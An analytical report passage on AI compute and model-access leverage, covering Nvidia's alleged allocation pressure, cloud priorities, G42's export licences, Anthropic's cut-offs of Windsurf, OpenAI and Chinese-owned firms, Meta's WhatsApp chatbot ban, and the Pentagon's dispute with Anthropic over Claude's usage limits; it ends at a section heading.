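In February 2024, two people accused Nvidia under their own names of holding back chips from customers who also bought from its competitors. Jonathan Ross, the founder of the chip start-up Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that customers had to pay Nvidia a year in advance and might then wait longer for delivery because they were buying from someone else. He said many people he met would deny the meeting if Nvidia heard of it. Scott Herkelman, who had run AMD's graphics business, responded online that Nvidia had learned to put nothing in writing: "They just don't ship after a customer has ordered." Both men had worked for Nvidia's competitors, and Ross was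 repeating what customers had told him. Ross has since joined Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its executives in December 2025.

The largest buyers were evidently not too afraid to use other chips. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy up to six gigawatts' worth of AMD GPUs, two weeks after announcing an even larger plan with Nvidia, and Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI the following February. The Information reported in 2024 that Nvidia had pressed Microsoft to buy its server racks but gave way when Microsoft refused. A small cloud company with one supplier and a large loan is much less able to refuse.

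| Claim about Nvidia | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| It invests in its own customers | Company filings | Document |
| It delays orders from buyers who use rival chips | Ross and Herkelman | Named testimony from competitors, partly second-hand |
| Buyers feared such delays | Unnamed employees of customers | Anonymous report |
| It offers more GPUs to buyers who also take its other products | Questions that US officials have reportedly asked | Anonymous report |
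| It puts companies it partly owns first | CoreWeave's early supply, which has other explanations | Inference |

The Groq deal may have done more to keep customers with Nvidia than any delay. Warren and Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips to run its models, but that the talks ended once Nvidia announced its licence. OpenAI later agreed to use three gigawatts of Nvidia capacity to run its models. Nvidia had made OpenAI's outside option worse without having to threaten OpenAI.

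### What the competition authorities have found

No authority has found that Nvidia punished a buyer through late deliveries, and none has publicly cleared it of doing so.

| Authority | What it is examining | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | How Nvidia sells chips, pressure on buyers, several acquisitions | Open, with no finding or lawsuit |
| French competition authority | Nvidia's conduct in the market for GPUs | Open, with no ruling |
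| European Commission | The purchase of the software company Run:ai | Approved without conditions in December 2024 |
| Chinese market regulator | Whether Nvidia kept promises it made in 2020 to supply China | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, with penalties possible |

The American investigation began under President Biden. By September 2024, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA is reportedly in the spotlight of the DoJ's AI antitrust probe*, the Justice Department had issued legally binding requests for information. Officials were looking into whether Nvidia penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Lawler reported in The Verge that Nvidia said it had asked the department and had "not been subpoenaed". The department may have used another kind of formal demand, or sent its demands only to other companies.

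By 2026 the investigation had widened. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) said the Justice Department had formally asked Nvidia for information on whether it had structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. Officials had reached no conclusion by September, and PYMNTS relayed a report that they might seek a financial penalty but were unlikely to try to undo the deal.

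In October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described Justice Department questions about Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, where developers share open AI models. The wider investigation still covered possible pressure on buyers. The most specific account of that part comes from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, where 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* cited unnamed sources who said officials were asking whether Nvidia had offered larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. When supply is fixed, such an offer is also a threat, because extra chips for buyers who accept leave fewer for those who refuse.

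The antitrust investigation was still running in November, one of three Justice Department proceedings that might involve Nvidia, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Semafor*. Such investigations often take years, so the lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence of Nvidia's guilt or innocence.

Investigators from France's competition authority raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In July 2026 the authority's head of investigations said the probe was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority's 2024 study of the AI market had warned that the industry depends on CUDA, the software through which developers program Nvidia's chips, and had raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. CUDA affects allocation because customers whose programs run only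 on Nvidia's chips cannot easily switch to another supplier instead of waiting.

The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software lets customers do more work with fewer GPUs. It thought Nvidia was probably dominant in GPUs for data centres, but did not expect the purchase to harm competition. The Commission was reviewing a merger, so its approval doesn't settle whether the complaints about late deliveries are justified.

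When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to continue supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising Nvidia's annual report, linked the finding to Nvidia's compliance with US export controls, under which it sold weaker chips in China. This preliminary finding is the only official one against Nvidia over supply, and it concerns a restriction that the US government imposed.

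### The GPUs that went to X instead of Tesla

Elon Musk's decision to move chips from one of his companies to another is much better documented than any complaint about Nvidia. In June 2024 CNBC published extracts from Nvidia's internal emails. According to a December 2023 memo, Musk was prioritizing the social network X over the carmaker Tesla by redirecting 12,000 H100 chips meant for Tesla to X. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 that X had on order for January and June. CNBC valued the chips at more than $500 million and reported that the swap delayed Tesla's supply by months. It also reported that Musk had asked Nvidia to give X and his AI company xAI, which worked closely together, priority over Tesla.

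Musk replied on X that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they "would have just sat in a warehouse". He added that an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost finished and would house 50,000 H100s.

Musk's explanation is plausible because it fits Nvidia's stated practice of not sending chips to unfinished data centres, and Tesla got a place in X's queue in return. But he gave it only after the emails came out, and the passage CNBC quoted attributes the swap to his priorities without mentioning a lack of space. Musk also had a say in how fast Tesla prepared its buildings. In April 2024 he told Tesla's investors that the company would increase its working H100s from 35,000 to 85,000 by the end of the year. An Nvidia employee noted in an email that his remarks conflicted with Tesla's bookings.

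The memo records the transfer and Musk did not dispute it, so it is about as certain as anything on chip allocation. The only evidence for the reason is his own account. Nvidia did not have to favour one customer over another, because Musk spoke for both. Tesla's other shareholders had no vote on the decision, although Musk owned a much larger share of X than of Tesla. Several of them sued him in Delaware that June, accusing him of diverting Tesla's talent and resources to xAI.

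Teams within one company also compete for chips, usually out of public view. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". He did not say how much of the promised share it received, but former colleagues told the press that it never got the full amount.

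### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

When Amazon, Google and Microsoft install new GPUs, they decide whether to rent them to customers or keep them for their own AI products and research.

Microsoft has been the most open about its order of priority. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that new capacity went first to Microsoft's own Copilot assistants and then to its research teams, and that Azure's customers got "the remainder". Azure grew by 39 percent that quarter. Hood said it would have grown by more than 40 percent if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. She is responsible for these figures, and a false statement to investors could bring a lawsuit.

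Azure's customers were already waiting for capacity. Hood had said the previous October that Microsoft had been short of capacity for many quarters and expected the shortage to last until at least mid-2026. Bloomberg reported that month, citing an internal forecast, that Microsoft was restricting new Azure subscriptions in parts of Virginia and Texas. Microsoft rented capacity from smaller clouds to relieve the shortage. Some of it was for Microsoft's own AI teams, which left more of the company's own servers for customers.

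Google has also been short of computing power for its own products. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that the company could have offered its video generator to more users of its Gemini app if it had had enough capacity, according to a recording CNBC heard. This is some evidence that cloud companies don't always serve themselves first.

Business Insider reported in late 2025, from internal documents, that capacity shortages at Bedrock, the service through which Amazon rents out AI models, had driven some customers to competitors. Epic Games, for example, took a $10 million Fortnite project to Google. Nothing in the report suggests that Amazon singled Epic out. Epic could leave because other clouds offer similar models, whereas it had found no commercial substitute for the iPhone's App Store.

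None of these cases shows a cloud company using a shortage to punish a customer or extract a concession. Hood described a general policy that applied to all Azure customers.

### What G42 gave up for American chips

A government that licenses exports can make its demands openly. The United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and extended the requirement to the United Arab Emirates and other countries in 2023. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. G42 needed those chips, and it had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

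The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American officials had privately pressed the Emiratis to cut G42's ties to China. Its sources were anonymous, but days later G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The next month G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

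On 16 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure. Microsoft said a binding agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, set security standards for the partnership. Smith later told Reuters that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if it broke its commitments. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, visited the Emirates twice during the talks. She told The New York Times that on new technology a country could not be in both China's camp and America's.

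G42 got Microsoft's money well before it got chips of its own.

| Date | What the US government allowed | Who received the chips |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip | Microsoft, for its data centres in the Emirates |
| September 2025 | The equivalent of another 60,400 A100s | Microsoft |
| November 2025 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB300s | G42 |

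The first two rows come from Microsoft's account in November 2025, and the third from the Commerce Department. G42 waited almost two years after Xiao's statement for a large licence in its own name. Until then the chips went to an American company that could control who used them, so Washington kept leverage over G42 even after G42 had changed its suppliers.

It is less clear how completely G42 gave up its Chinese ties. The evidence that it removed Chinese equipment comes from statements by G42 and people involved in the deal, and nobody has published an independent audit. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm also under Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had held G42's Chinese investments. If so, G42 itself met the demand, but Tahnoon may have kept influence over the stakes.

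The demand and G42's response are well established, because people on both sides described them on the record. The evidence linking them to the 2025 licences is weaker. By then Donald Trump was president, and the Emirates had promised very large investments in the United States. The New York Times reported that, during the chip talks, an Emirati investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon had used a digital currency from the Trump family's company for a $2 billion deal. It found no evidence that either side had explicitly traded one for the other, and the White House denied any connection.

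Washington's leverage was limited because, if it held out too long, the Emirates could buy Huawei's chips, which were slower and scarcer but came without American conditions. Nvidia makes that argument in its August 2026 filing, warning that licensing encourages customers in the Middle East to look for alternatives and that officials may not decide on a licence before "significant business opportunities evaporate". Like its own customers before it, Nvidia was objecting to a delay it could not shorten or easily challenge.

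## AI companies and platforms that cut off competitors

Most companies that sell AI products rent a model that runs on its developer's servers, and the developer often sells competing products. Between June 2025 and April 2026 Anthropic cut off or restricted a coding start-up, OpenAI, Chinese-controlled companies, and subscribers who ran its Claude models inside other companies' tools. In the same period Meta closed WhatsApp's business interface to every general-purpose chatbot except its own.

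### How a developer refuses a hosted model

Each request to a hosted model's API includes a secret key that identifies the customer's account, and the model developer's server checks the key before the model answers. If the developer closes the account, the customer's requests immediately fail, and any feature of the customer's product that needs the model stops working.

The developer can also keep the account open but supply less. Rate limits cap how many requests, and how much text, an account may send each minute. A hobbyist may not notice a lower cap, but it may cripple a product with a million users. Some developers withhold only their newest model, which hurts a customer whose competitors already have it. Regional blocks turn away customers based on their internet address, billing details or ownership. Customers can get around these blocks by sending requests through a server abroad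 or buying from a reseller.

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. These terms can't prevent such use by themselves, but they give the developer grounds to close an account. Broader clauses put more customers at risk, since the large developers now sell coding assistants, search and office tools as well as models.

A developer cannot cut anyone off from a model whose weights are public if they run it themselves. As Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains, anyone can download such a model, run it and build on it. The copy keeps working even if the developer later changes its mind. A licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer would have to sue to enforce it. Users also need GPUs, and a cloud company could refuse to run the model, but they could then move it to another provider. The developer is equally unable to cut off dangerous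 users who run the model on their own machines. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and many of its users wanted Claude to write their code. In the spring of 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. At the start of June Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said he had less than five days' notice. Anthropic had also not given Windsurf direct access to Claude 4 when it released the model in May, although Windsurf's competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it, according to The American Bazaar.

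Anthropic first said it was reserving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Mohan answered that Windsurf had wanted to pay for all the capacity it used. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for the cut and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which may well have been real but does not explain why Windsurf lost capacity while its competitors did not. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the purchase, so Anthropic was refusing to supply a company that was still independent as far as the public knew.

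Windsurf immediately cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and removed the affected Claude models for free and trial users, Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reported. Paying users could still use Claude 4 in Windsurf by entering a key from their own Anthropic account. Windsurf soon found other providers that could run the older Claude models, but it had none for Claude 4, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

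OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July, reportedly over Microsoft's rights to Windsurf's technology. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes how Google then hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. Cognition announced that Windsurf once again had full access to the latest Claude models. Anthropic had evidently objected to OpenAI owning Windsurf, not to anything Windsurf did.

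### OpenAI's loss of Claude, August 2025

Anthropic cut off OpenAI, one of its customers, from the Claude API in the summer of 2025, and the decision became public on 1 August. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had been using Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). The terms prohibit reverse engineering and the development of competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

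OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models at coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard" and said it was disappointed by the cutoff, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Developers do routinely test each other's models, but engineers can also use the results to find where their own model falls behind, which helps them build a competing product. Anthropic accepted part of OpenAI's case by promising continued access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, The American Bazaar reported.

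It is unclear how much OpenAI lost. The company released GPT-5 on 7 August, six days after the cut-off became public, and none of its products ran on Claude.

### Chinese-controlled companies

OpenAI blocked China a year before Anthropic tightened its own rules. In June 2024 it warned developers there that from 9 July it would stop API traffic from countries it did not support, and gave no further reason. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu offered those developers free usage and help switching. Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure.

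In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to any company majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever it operates, and applied the same rule to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Decoder reported that the change closed a loophole that had let such companies buy Claude from abroad. Anthropic argued that foreign subsidiaries could pass its technology to military users, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). An executive put the cost to Anthropic in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That overlooks OpenAI's block, though restricting customers by ownership rather than location was new.

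Zhipu responded almost immediately by offering Claude's customers free usage and a migration plan. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that the absence of OpenAI's products had already encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own models. Others seem to have evaded the ban. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. If so, the ban made it harder to use Claude openly in a product but did not keep it from the competitors Anthropic most wanted to exclude.

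### Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools

Anthropic charges developers who use Claude through its API by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, which buys far more usage for the money. Some outside tools let subscribers use the cheaper plan for automated work. According to VentureBeat, OpenCode, a free coding tool, did this by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, the company's own coding tool.

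On 9 January 2026 Claude subscribers found that third-party tools such as OpenCode had stopped working. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the unauthorised tools were causing technical problems and that outside developers should use the API. Anthropic lifted the account bans that its filters had imposed. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the block a "paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code", in a post quoted in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. With OpenAI's help, OpenCode quickly released a version that ran on ChatGPT subscriptions, and some users cancelled their Claude subscriptions, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

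In February, Anthropic updated its consumer terms to restrict the use of subscriptions with outside tools. Late on Friday 3 April, it announced that subscriptions would stop covering these tools that weekend, including OpenClaw, an agent that can work around the clock. The Decoder (2026) reported that subscribers got a one-time credit worth a month's fee. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) noted that they could still use Claude in those tools if they paid by usage.

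By then Anthropic's stated reason was cost. A flat fee is set for a person, who stops to read and sleep, whereas an agent can run continuously. Google's behaviour supports that explanation, because in February it had blocked, without warning, subscribers who used its Gemini models through OpenClaw. But Anthropic also had a competitive interest, since the subscription still covered its own Claude Code and OpenClaw's creator had joined OpenAI in February.

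In May Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again but limited the expense with a separate monthly credit. OpenAI was meanwhile trying to attract dissatisfied users to Codex, its coding agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta's leverage over chatbot makers comes from its users, since it supplies none of their models. Several AI companies had used WhatsApp's API for businesses to offer their assistants as contacts that people could message. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to bar AI providers whose technology was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer, and Meta alone would decide which providers that covered. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026), written for Brazil's competition authority, CADE, reproduces the text. An airline could still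 use a chatbot to answer its passengers, but a company whose product was the chatbot had to leave by 15 January 2026, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained built into WhatsApp.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity announced that their assistants would leave WhatsApp, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI had more than 50 million users there, but it could send them to its own app, which hundreds of millions of people already used. Luzia and Zapia, two smaller companies popular in Latin America, reached most of their Brazilian users through WhatsApp. They complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, in November.

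Meta argued that the chatbots overloaded its systems and that their makers paid nothing. It charges businesses for marketing messages and expects that revenue to cover their free replies to customers, but chatbots only send replies. This is a fair argument for charging chatbot makers but a weak one for excluding them, and CADE's investigators thought a less drastic measure might have solved the problem. Meta also said the companies had their own apps and websites, but these may not be equivalent. Gomes pointed out that Brazilian mobile operators often don't count WhatsApp against a customer's data allowance, so a chatbot inside WhatsApp costs nothing to use, while the chatbot's own app uses up paid data.

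| Authority | Order to Meta | Meta's response | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 24 December 2025: suspend the new terms | Exempted users with Italian phone numbers | The European Commission brought Italy into its own case in April 2026 |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026: suspend the ban | Won a temporary court stay, then announced a fee per message | In April CADE ruled that the fee broke the order, with a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complies |
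| European Commission | 9 June 2026: restore free access within five working days | Appealed to the EU's General Court in August | The order stands until the case ends, or June 2029 at the latest |

The Italian and European orders appear in the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) and the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). CADE announced the Brazilian fine in April. All three are interim measures, which protect competition during an investigation, and no authority has yet decided that Meta broke the law.

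The dispute turned from access to price on 4 March 2026, when Meta readmitted the chatbots in Europe for a fee. In Brazil it set the price at $0.0625 for each message a chatbot sent, the rate for marketing messages, according to Digital Policy Alert. For someone who gets ten answers a day, that comes to

10 × 30 × $0.0625 = $18.75 a month,

close to the $20 that OpenAI charges for its standard ChatGPT subscription. A company that gives its assistant away could not pay that for long. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said of the European fee that it was so high that access remained blocked in practice (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

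Meta replied that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's claims that chatbots did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

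The law firm Steptoe says the main legal question is whether WhatsApp is indispensable to chatbot makers or only attractive. EU law has traditionally obliged a dominant company to share its facilities only if competitors cannot do without them. Meta would have a good chance of winning under that test, at least against OpenAI. But in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed the requirement for platforms that a company has built for others to use. The Commission describes WhatsApp's interface in almost those terms, as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

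### Rival models and open weights as substitutes

A company that loses access to one hosted model can usually rent another. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, and OpenCode's quick switch to ChatGPT shows that a rival provider may even help with the move. A company has fewer options if it competes with all four providers or if they exclude it because of its owners' nationality. It can then use open-weight models, if they are good enough.

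The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the tests. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared when closed and open models reached the same scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide for a customer, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally.

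A delay of this length affects some firms much more than others. A firm that uses a model to sort invoices would hardly notice it and would probably save money. A coding tool whose competitors have the newest Claude could lose customers within weeks, which is why access to Claude 4 mattered so much to Windsurf. Interconnects observes that closed models continue to make more valuable tasks possible, so many users keep paying for them even as open models improve.

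Open weights can still strengthen a customer that keeps using closed models, because it can build its own model on them and still have a product to sell if it loses a supplier. Cursor, for example, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had published.

### Changes of conduct and changes of supplier

Anthropic's cut-offs mostly changed where its customers got their models. Windsurf could have broken off its talks with OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic asked it to, and OpenAI's attempt to buy it failed for other reasons. OpenAI carried on with GPT-5. No Chinese owner is known to have sold a majority stake in a company so that the company could keep Claude. In these cases Anthropic seems to have wanted to deny a competitor its product, which it could do without anyone giving in.

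The subscription limits came closer to coercion, because Anthropic offered a way to comply. Users who wanted Claude in an outside tool had to pay by usage, and those who stayed with Claude did. Anthropic also partly relented, bringing back an allowance for outside tools less than six weeks after the April announcement. It may have planned the allowance all along, but OpenAI's willingness to take its customers gave it a reason to hurry.

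The chatbot makers on WhatsApp had no equivalent platform to move to, much as Epic had no other app store on the iPhone, so they went to the authorities. Meta, the gatekeeper, then changed its conduct. It exempted Italy from its ban after one order, and replaced the ban with a fee while two other authorities were pressing it. How much Meta conceded depended on what each authority could enforce.

The strongest effect of refusing a model to a company that a competitor may acquire probably doesn't appear in public cases. After Kaplan's remark, founders whose start-ups relied on several developers' models had to consider that if they sold to one developer, the company might lose access to the others' models. Some may have turned down an offer or accepted a lower price for that reason, and outsiders wouldn't recognize either decision as the result of a possible cut-off.

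## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

Anthropic restricted who could use Claude when it cut off Windsurf, OpenAI and Chinese-owned companies, but its dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was about what a customer could do with the model. From autumn 2025 the department wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, and Anthropic insisted on keeping two prohibitions. In February 2026 the government stopped bargaining and took measures against the rest of Anthropic's business.

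### How Claude reached the military

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, at first through other companies. The main route, described in Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), was through Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments. Palantir offered Claude inside a system accredited for Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's tier for secret information, and Amazon's cloud hosted it. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trained for national security customers. The ordinary commercial version may refuse to work with classified material.

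In July 2025 Anthropic announced its first large direct agreement with the Pentagon, a two-year contract to develop prototypes. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under the contract but had not promised to spend that much. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards at the same time. The Pentagon therefore had contracts with four suppliers, but Claude was the first of the leading models on its classified networks.

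Palantir and the other companies that delivered Claude had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. The military version was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited two uses:

- **Lethal autonomous warfare**, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Anthropic did not object to partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine.
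- **Mass surveillance of Americans**, such as combining location records, browsing histories and social contacts into profiles of people's lives.

These limits existed only in the contracts, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block uses it had prohibited. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force.

### From "all lawful uses" to a deadline

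In September 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million military and civilian staff. The department then insisted for the first time on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two prohibitions. The platform opened on 9 December with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

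Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. They had already clashed in early December over a hypothetical attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael asked about a scenario in which Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two sides later gave starkly different accounts of such a conversation.

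Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. Both sides may be describing the same offer. A vendor that promises to consider exceptions by phone may think it is being flexible, but an officer with minutes to stop a missile would take it to mean that the vendor has to give permission.

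On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy. In an AI strategy issued that day (Department of War, 2026), he called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Defense One (2026) explained that under this wording a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard for military force in general. The department had long preferred a stricter standard for autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control", which Hegseth did not explicitly withdraw.

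In the same strategy, Hegseth ordered programme managers to buy AI systems whose parts an outside company could replace without the main contractor's help. Such systems would shorten the time the military needs to switch suppliers, but the order came too late to help with Claude.

Michael's emails became blunter that month. He called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and offered it "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the military does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei answered that the limits were based on what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

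Both sides also argued in public. In a long essay in January, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on how democracies use AI. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met in Washington on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic three days, until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses", a clause his own officials had until July to put into contracts. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply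 Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on Thursday, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company could not "in good conscience" agree and offering to help the department change suppliers if it preferred. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called him "a liar" with a "God complex". President Trump announced the first penalty at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline.

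### The government's instruments

| Instrument | Legal basis | Whom it would reach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | Ordinary procurement rules | Anthropic's direct work for the Pentagon | The department cancelled the agreement |
| Compulsory supply | Defense Production Act | Anthropic itself | Hegseth threatened it on 24 February |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Two statutes, of 2010 and 2018 | Anthropic's part in Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | Hegseth announced it on 27 February and signed it on 3 March |
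| Order to stop using Claude | None cited | Every federal agency | Trump announced it on 27 February |
| Ban on commercial dealings | None | Every company that does business with the military | Hegseth announced it on 27 February |

Procurement rules let an agency end a contract for the government's convenience. It can also negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor, or debar a company after notice and a hearing. Anthropic never disputed the department's right to stop buying from it. But losing the contract was a weak threat, because it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. According to Amodei, Anthropic had already given up more than that by refusing Chinese-controlled customers. A sudden break would also have hurt the department, since removing Claude from its systems could take months, according to Fortune (2026).

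Of the five instruments, only the Defense Production Act could have given the military what it had asked for. The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. It is much less clear that the president can use it to make a company supply a product on terms the company has never offered, and Anthropic has never provided a model without a usage policy. Such an order would have ended up in court, and Hegseth did not issue one.

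The designation rested on two laws with similar definitions of a supply-chain risk: the danger that an adversary or other hostile actor will sabotage a system or maliciously add unwanted functions to it. The first law, passed in 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The second is part of a 2018 act on federal purchasing and can lead an interagency council to exclude a company from the whole government. Both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 act also gives the company 30 days to answer the allegations, but Hegseth relied on an exception for cases where national security urgently requires immediate action.

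Congress wrote the 2018 act with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in mind. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the only known earlier use of the act was against a Swiss company with Russian backing. Officials who spoke to Defense One (2026) called the designation of Anthropic legally "dubious", and one who manages information security called it "ideological". The order of events supports their criticism, since Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was directing the designation, but Michael's four-page memorandum giving the reasons for it is dated 2 March.

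Trump extended the dispute to agencies that had no part in it by ordering every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". This included departments that have no weapons and use Claude for office work. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

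### The ban on contractors, taken literally

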